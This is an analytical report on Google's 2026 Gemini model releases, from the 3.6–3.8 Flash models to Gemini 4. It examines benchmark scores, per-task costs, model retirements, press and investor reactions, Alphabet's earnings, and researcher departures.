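Artificial Analysis gave 3.7 Flash a score of 56, up 4 points from 3.6 Flash. The gains were mostly in agent work. It scored 8 points higher on Terminal-Bench, and its rating on the office test GDPval-AA rose 103 points to 1525. That gap implies that judges would prefer its work to 3.6 Flash's about 64% of the time. It also came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents in simulated business software, with 62.7% against 51.2% for OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

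Google launched 3.7 Flash at half the launch price of 3.6 Flash. Until the end of 2026, a million tokens cost $0.75 as input and $3.75 as output. Artificial Analysis reported that 3.7 Flash cost 30% less per task than 3.6 Flash. Google also halved the price of 3.6 Flash in August, and the 30% figure only makes sense if Artificial Analysis used the old price. It implies that 3.6 Flash cost about $0.57 per task, compared with $0.40 for 3.7 Flash. At the halved price, 3.6 Flash would cost about $0.29, making 3.7 Flash about 40% more expensive. A comparison that Artificial Analysis published in September implies a smaller gap of nearly 20%.

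The extra cost presumably comes from more reasoning and steps. Google said 3.7 Flash "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls. In July, it had promoted 3.6 Flash for using less reasoning and fewer steps.

### Gemini 3.8 Flash and the agent loops

Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 when Google released it on September 2, and Artificial Analysis called it the cheapest model at its level of intelligence. It improved most on the banking test, where it gained 12 points to reach 45%. But it used an average of 48,000 output tokens per task, 30% more than 3.7 Flash. That is about twice the roughly 23,000 that 3.6 Flash used in July, although Artificial Analysis had updated some of its tests since then.

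The results at lower thinking levels show how much of the progress came from using more tokens:

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 52 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 59 | $0.58 |

At about 40 cents a task, 3.8 Flash scores 57 on this index and 3.7 Flash scores 56. At about 25 cents, 3.8 Flash scores a point lower than 3.7 Flash but costs slightly less. So 3.8 Flash is hardly better at equal cost, and customers get most of the 3-point gain only by paying more per task. Its higher maximum performance is useful for hard problems.

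All these costs depend on the temporary discount. The standard price of $1.50 and $7.50 is due to return in January 2027, and a task at the high level would then cost about $1.16. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 57 at $0.53.

The models were also slower in use than in launch measurements. Artificial Analysis measured 1.7 minutes per task for 3.7 Flash at launch and 2.2 minutes three weeks later. At roughly 37,000 tokens per task, its speed would have fallen from about 340 tokens per second to about 280. Gemini 3.5 Flash had also slowed after its release. 3.8 Flash took 2.5 minutes per task at launch.

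Google said that long-running loops of AI agents, which "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models", had further accelerated its development of 3.8 Flash. Shunyu Yao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the model a "giant leap for RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. Shao points out that Google's earlier claims were more modest than this one about Gemini itself. In May, Google described two agents building and playing a game in a "self-improvement loop", and in August, three agents helping to train a robotics model.

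Google gave no figure for how much time the loops saved or how much of the improvement came from them. The fast release schedule doesn't show this either, because 3.7 Flash followed 3.6 Flash almost as quickly, and Google hadn't credited such loops with refining 3.7 Flash. The loops may well have automated useful parts of the work, such as running tests and adjusting training, but the October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant speed-up of Google's AI research as a whole.

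Google toned down another claim within a day. In its developer documentation, it had called 3.8 Flash "state-of-the-art" at long software engineering tasks. On September 3, it changed this to "strong results" on coding benchmarks, according to Tech Dev Notes.

### How long Google supported 3.6 Flash

The Google Cloud page for Gemini 3.6 Flash lists the model's retirement date as November 19, 2026, 121 days after its release. Under Google Cloud's general rules, a model closes to new customers a month before its retirement date, and nobody can use it after that date.

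That date applies only to the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, the service for businesses. Google Cloud still listed 3.6 Flash as a supported model on November 16, and its release notes through November 23 don't mention a shutdown. Google may have retired the model on schedule without a separate notice or extended the date.

Developers using the Gemini API kept 3.6 Flash for longer. Google announced a feature on November 19 that works with "Gemini 3.6 and later models", and as of December 3 the API changelog did not list the model's withdrawal.

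Google kept 3.6 Flash available there even after withdrawing its successor, 3.7 Flash, on October 8. It had offered 3.7 Flash for eight weeks, and began sending requests for it to 3.8 Flash. The same day, Google withdrew 3.5 Flash and began sending requests for that model to 3.6 Flash. It probably wanted to move 3.5 Flash users to a similar model that writes less, since 3.8 Flash writes far more.

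Automatic rerouting keeps most software running, but it can change results even when the developer changes nothing. For example, software written for 3.5 Flash may depend on the temperature setting or on pre-written answer openings, and 3.6 Flash supports neither. A company that has tested its product on one model would have to test it again on the next, and with Flash models changing every few weeks, that could become a regular expense.

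### Gemini 4

After Google said in July that it was training Gemini 4, 9to5Google expected the model in November or December, based on past releases, but Google gave the first version, Gemini 4 Argon, to vetted security teams on October 1 and made it generally available on October 13. That was about three and a half months after the missed date for 3.5 Pro. By then, 3.1 Pro had been Google's top Pro model for almost eight months.

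Google dropped the names Pro and Flash for the new models and named them after chemical elements:

| Model | Generally available | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Google's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | $4.00 / $20.00 since December 1 | Complex coding, agent, maths and science tasks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | $2.00 / $10.00 through November 30, then $4.00 / $20.00 | Most capable reasoning model |
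| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 12 | $1.50 / $7.50 | Speed and efficiency in everyday coding and agent work |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | $3.00 / $15.00 | Frontier-level intelligence with fast completion |

Hydrogen is the closest thing to a new Flash model. It has the same price as 3.6 Flash at launch, and Google wrote Hydrogen's migration guide for users of 3.8 Flash. Argon and Carbon took the place 3.5 Pro would have had, and cost more than 3.1 Pro's $2.00 and $12.00.

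Gemini 4 models can also write much longer responses than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which is limited to 65,536 output tokens. They can continue a response in further segments until the input and output together reach about a million tokens.

Independent measurements put Google much closer to the top than it had been in the summer. Kan and colleagues had ranked Gemini eighth or ninth in August, and Shao reported that 3.8 Flash was tenth on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. In November, AiSeek's headline put Neon third overall. Kan and colleagues had written that Google had no chance of having the best model again, and that they didn't expect Gemini 4 to reverse its decline. Gemini 4 did reverse it within about three months, and ruling out a return to the top now looks far too confident.

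They had acknowledged that new leadership might improve Google's chances, though they thought it very unlikely. Gemini 4 is a poor test of that idea because Google started training it before Hassabis stepped back.

It is harder to say how much Neon improved on Carbon. Artificial Analysis found that Neon was slightly more intelligent and cost about 17% less per task. However, Neon has an extra thinking level, xhigh, that Google Cloud doesn't list for Carbon. AiSeek's ranking was for Neon at xhigh, and if Artificial Analysis also used that level, some of the gain in intelligence may come from longer reasoning.

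The cost comparison depends on which price Artificial Analysis used for Carbon, which was still on its introductory rate when Neon came out. At that rate, Carbon's tokens cost a third less than Neon's, so Neon would have had to use about 45% fewer tokens to be 17% cheaper. At Carbon's standard rate, Neon could have used about 11% more tokens and still been 17% cheaper. Carbon's price doubled to the standard rate on December 1, so Neon should now be at least 17% cheaper either way.

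Gemini 4 models are replacing each other as quickly as the Flash models did. On December 1, Google announced that it would withdraw Argon on December 15, nine weeks after its general release, and redirect Argon's requests to Carbon. Token prices are the same for both, but Google warned that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, so some customers will pay more and wait longer for each request.

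## How rivals, the press and investors responded

Some journalists and industry analysts saw the July launch as Google giving customers the cheaper AI they were asking for, while others saw the small models as stand-ins for the delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. Evidence supported both views, though Google's prices were less competitive than the first group implied. Investors cared more about the Pro delay than the launch. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on the day Bloomberg reported the delay, compared with 0.8% by midday on launch day.

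### The market on July 21

Google's main rivals had all released new models that summer. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in early July, Meta had Muse Spark 1.1, xAI had Grok 4.5, and Anthropic had Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Like Google, OpenAI promoted efficiency. It emphasised how efficiently GPT-5.6 Sol handled agentic coding, according to eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026).

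Google had also missed an unusually good time to release a flagship. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export control order on June 12, and the curbs ended in late June after Anthropic added safeguards, as Babu reported. For about two weeks, Anthropic's strongest models were offline and GPT-5.6 was not yet out. A strong 3.5 Pro would have faced little new competition in that period, although the government might have asked Google for a delay too.

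Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's newest general model, scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 had scored 55 in June. Judging Google by a Flash model is a little unfair, but its top model, 3.1 Pro, was five months old. A few weeks later, SemiAnalysis ranked Gemini eighth or ninth.

This was a reversal from eight months earlier, when the November 2025 launch of Gemini 3 put Google back at the front of the field and led OpenAI to declare an internal "code red", according to Reuters' *Google updates lightweight Gemini models, but flagship still delayed* (2026).

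Google also faced pressure from Chinese companies, which were offering open-weight models at very low prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 44 on the index in June at $0.04 per task, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 36 at $0.09.

Many customers wanted lower bills. "Companies are already blowing through their annual token budgets, and it's only May," Pichai said that spring, as Constantin reported. He also said companies could save over $1 billion a year by moving most of their AI work to Gemini, according to Reuters.

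A single company would save $1 billion a year only if it moved about 84 trillion tokens to 3.6 Flash, assuming that 90% were input, 10% were output and none were cached. A million tokens would then cost $2.10 at 3.6 Flash's launch price, compared with $14 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for its top models. Nearly 500 Google Cloud customers had each processed more than one trillion tokens in the past year, according to Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Most of them could still save millions of dollars.

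### Two readings of the launch

Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* was the main source of the view that Google was using the launch to compete on price. Axios argued that competition had moved from "benchmark bragging rights" to offering the best model at the lowest price, and that Google was building a range of models for different jobs and budgets instead of relying on one flagship.

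Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) attributed Google's emphasis on efficiency to open-source models and to businesses complaining about AI budgets. It also said Google had "almost looked quiet" next to OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Gemini with cheaper models and a bug-hunter* (2026) similarly described the launch as part of a push to run agents more cheaply.

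Constantin was the most openly disappointed. The article's headline said Google had shipped three cheap models "but not the one that matters", and its opening called them Google's answer to "a summer of being outrun". The Decoder concluded that without a Pro model, Google was losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic and even Meta.

The technology news site Thurrott said Google was releasing the models "to make up for" the delay. Jim Lundy, an analyst at Aragon Research, put it more mildly in *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, describing them as interim models that bridged the gap.

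Reuters reported the launch neutrally but wrote that "all eyes" were on 3.5 Pro, which Wall Street saw as a sign of whether Google could keep up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Google announces Gemini 3.6 Flash and cybersecurity AI* (2026) summed up Google's "usual claims" about 3.6 Flash as "marginally more capable and better at coding", which fits the model's unchanged index score. Ars Technica also noted that Google had already deprecated 3.5 Flash, the highlight of its May conference. Google kept 3.5 Flash running until October, which gave developers time to switch.

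The two groups agreed on more than their headlines suggest. Axios also noted the missing flagship, and Constantin recognised that Google was betting that most AI work doesn't need a frontier model. They differed mainly on whether a company could do without the best model.

### What customers were buying

Google's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up 38% from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The figure Google gave in February was just over 10 billion. The July models could not have contributed much to the latest increase, so it reflects demand for earlier Gemini models more than for the new ones, including demand for 3.5 Flash after the price rise in May.

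However, growth was steady rather than accelerating. Google added about 6 billion tokens a minute in each of the two periods, so the percentage increase fell from about 60% to 38%. A chip shortage could explain this. Google said it was still supply-constrained, so demand may have exceeded what it could serve.

Token volume can also rise without customers getting more work done. On the Artificial Analysis tests, 3.5 Flash seems to have needed more than four times as many input tokens as Gemini 3 Flash. A customer who switched from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.5 Flash for agent work could have added a lot to Google's token total while doing the same tasks.

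Alphabet (2026) reported that cloud revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion in the second quarter. But Google Cloud sells much more than access to Gemini, including storage, data analysis, security software and rented chips. It had also begun selling its TPU chips for use in customers' data centres, although Alphabet said growth had accelerated even without those sales.

The model APIs could have brought in roughly $6 billion a quarter, or about 25% of cloud revenue, assuming 22 billion tokens a minute at the same blended price as before, $2.10 per million tokens. If 90% of the input were cached, the figure would be about $3 billion. Actual API revenue depends on which models customers used and what discounts they got, and these estimates exclude subscriptions to products built on Gemini. Even so, the 82% growth is weak evidence that customers preferred Google's models to those of its rivals.

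Pichai made a similar point when an analyst asked what would protect Google if every company's models became equally good. He said customers come to Google for complete products in areas such as security and data analysis, and that the model is "just an ingredient". He added that Google would offer other companies' models in those products too. This is a good reason to think Google Cloud could keep growing with a second-best model, but it doesn't help a developer who only wants the best coding agent.

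Google's list prices are the strongest evidence against the view that it was winning on price. GPT-5.6 Luna was cheaper than 3.6 Flash for both input and output. 3.5 Flash-Lite had lower token prices than the small models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but DeepSeek V4 Pro scored better on the index and cost less per task.

On the earnings call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether Google was right to compete at the cheap end of the market when it had become so crowded. Pichai replied that Google was committed to "the full Pareto frontier", meaning the best available model at each price.

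By that definition, DeepSeek V4 Pro kept Flash-Lite off the frontier on the index. It was unclear whether Gemini 3.6 Flash was on it, since Luna scored a point higher at lower token prices. Google's model could be cheaper per task only if it used considerably fewer tokens. Google could still compete on speed, on long documents and for companies unwilling to use a Chinese model. It halved the price of 3.6 Flash in August, which suggests that the launch price was too high.

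The Flash models may not have been substitutes for 3.5 Pro. On July 16, Google had already said it was testing "an upgraded Flash model" alongside 3.5 Pro, so it probably would have released 3.6 Flash anyway. Google also needs cheap models for its own products. PPC Land reported that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had more than a billion monthly users and that their queries were about three times as long as ordinary searches. Google was adding Flash-Lite to Search, where even a small saving per answer matters.

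But the critics were right that Google had no flagship to compete with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, which Reuters said had become an especially lucrative use of AI. High AI bills gave companies a reason to want cheaper models, but they also show that companies had been buying a lot of AI, some of it at high prices. When Google released 3.7 Flash in August, Axios wrote that the company still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier.

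### The share price

Alphabet's shares moved much more on news about the flagship and its staff than on the launch:

| Date | News | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Gemini co-leader Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI | Down nearly 7% during the day |
| July 16 | Bloomberg reports that 3.5 Pro is months behind schedule | Down 4.4% at the close |
| July 21 | Google announces the three Flash models | Down 0.8% at midday |
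| July 22 | Alphabet reports results after the market closes | Up 0.8% at first, then down more than 3% |

On July 16, the shares closed at $354.64, down 4.4% from the day before, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). Axios reported that by midday on July 21 they had fallen nearly 6% "since Thursday". That figure must include the drop on Thursday, July 16, because a further 6% fall from that day's close would have taken the price below $334, and it was still above $340 on July 22. About three-quarters of the decline therefore happened on the day of the Bloomberg report. A fall of 0.8% is an ordinary daily move and is little evidence of what investors thought of the new models.

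In *Alphabet's Gemini delay, spending worries loom over earnings*, Deborah Mary Sophia and Rashika Singh of Reuters reported that Alphabet's shares had fallen about 9% since late April, when the company announced a 63% jump in cloud sales. If the June 22 fall lasted until the close, it and the July 16 fall together came to about 11%, and the shares rose slightly over all the other days combined. This suggests that worries about Google's AI models significantly lowered the share price, though the wider market could have caused some of the fall on those two days.

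Alphabet's shares were still up nearly 13% for the year, the second-best result among the seven largest US technology companies. Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager, told Reuters that Google was "missing the boat on AI coding" but that its strategy was "all about the ecosystem".

### The earnings call

Alphabet's results the next day were better than analysts expected. Revenue rose 24% to $119.8 billion, against a forecast of $117.06 billion, according to *Alphabet's SpaceX stake fuels a $98 billion gain, beating estimates* (Ortutay, 2026). Cloud revenue grew 82%, while analysts had expected 64%.

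Net income was $112.1 billion, about four times as much as a year earlier, but most of it came from a $98 billion gain, mainly from the rising value of Alphabet's stakes in other companies. Ortutay attributed the gain mostly to SpaceX, which had gone public in June. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* attributed about $80 billion of it to Alphabet's stake in Anthropic. These accounts conflict, but neither links the gain to Gemini sales. Operating income, which excludes such gains, rose 30% to $40.8 billion.

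Alphabet's spending was less welcome news. The company spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in the quarter, mostly AI infrastructure, while its operations brought in $39.1 billion in cash, leaving free cash flow at minus $5.9 billion. It also raised its 2026 spending plan by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion, and expected a significant increase in 2027.

Finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said planned spending had gone up mainly because Google was getting new capacity sooner. In the meantime, it would rent computing power from other companies, which would slightly reduce profit margins. Alphabet had already increased its debt from about $16 billion to almost $100 billion in a year and announced plans to raise about $85 billion by selling shares.

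Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how confident Pichai was that Gemini could stay at the frontier. Pichai said Google was still there on "many attributes" but needed to improve at coding. He cited 3.6 Flash's gain of more than 10 points on DeepSWE, then turned to Gemini 4, saying Google was "very committed and very confident".

Gemini 3.6 Flash improved on DeepSWE, but that didn't settle the question because it still trailed Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, by 18 points. The promise about Gemini 4 was more relevant, but analysts couldn't check it in July.

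In *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, Deborah Mary Sophia and Kenrick Cai of Reuters described Pichai's tone as "unusually defensive". The Next Web called his admission about coding "unusually candid", although he had said much the same in May.

Lundy was more impressed and saw Pichai's plan for nearly monthly releases as a permanent change in how companies sell AI models. Lundy advised customers to ask suppliers how they would handle frequent model retirements, and the advice proved useful when Google withdrew 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. Lundy also argued that rivals without Google's money and chips would struggle to keep up. This was harder to believe in July, when analysts were asking why Google was slower than its rivals.

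Ortutay reported that the shares rose by $2.71 in early after-hours trading, but Sophia and Cai reported that they were soon down more than 3%. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) attributed the decline to negative free cash flow and the higher spending plan. This seems likely, since investors had already known about the 3.5 Pro delay for six days. Pichai may also have contributed by suggesting in his answers that Google's real response to its rivals would be Gemini 4, which didn't have a release date either.

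### The researchers who left

Several news reports linked Google's problems to the loss of well-known researchers. Shazeer and John Jumper had both left for rivals. Shazeer co-led Gemini and had returned to Google in 2024 through a deal with Character.AI, a startup he co-founded. Jumper, a Nobel laureate, was a senior figure at Google DeepMind. Axios reported that Meta had also hired prominent Google researchers in recent months.

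Alphabet was heading for its worst day in about a year when investors learned of Shazeer's move, according to RTTNews' *Alphabet Shares Fall As AI Talent Departures And Competitive Concerns Weigh*. The link between his departure and the share price is fairly strong, but RTTNews also mentioned wider worries about competition, so his departure may not explain the whole fall.

There is much less evidence that the departures delayed 3.5 Pro. Google had already postponed the model at its May conference, a month before the news about Shazeer, and Pichai acknowledged there that the company was behind on agentic coding. Losing a co-leader just before the June deadline could easily have made things worse, but it can't have caused a weakness Google had already admitted. Jumper won the Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein shapes, so that departure is even harder to connect to a coding problem.

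Some researchers may also have left because they already thought Google was falling behind. Others had reasons unrelated to Gemini's performance. Axios reported that some had cited Google's ties with the US military, and that OpenAI, Meta and the AI company Thinking Machines were offering very large pay packages. Google lost more of Gemini's leaders in August and still released Gemini 4 in October, although those leaders may have done much of the work before leaving.
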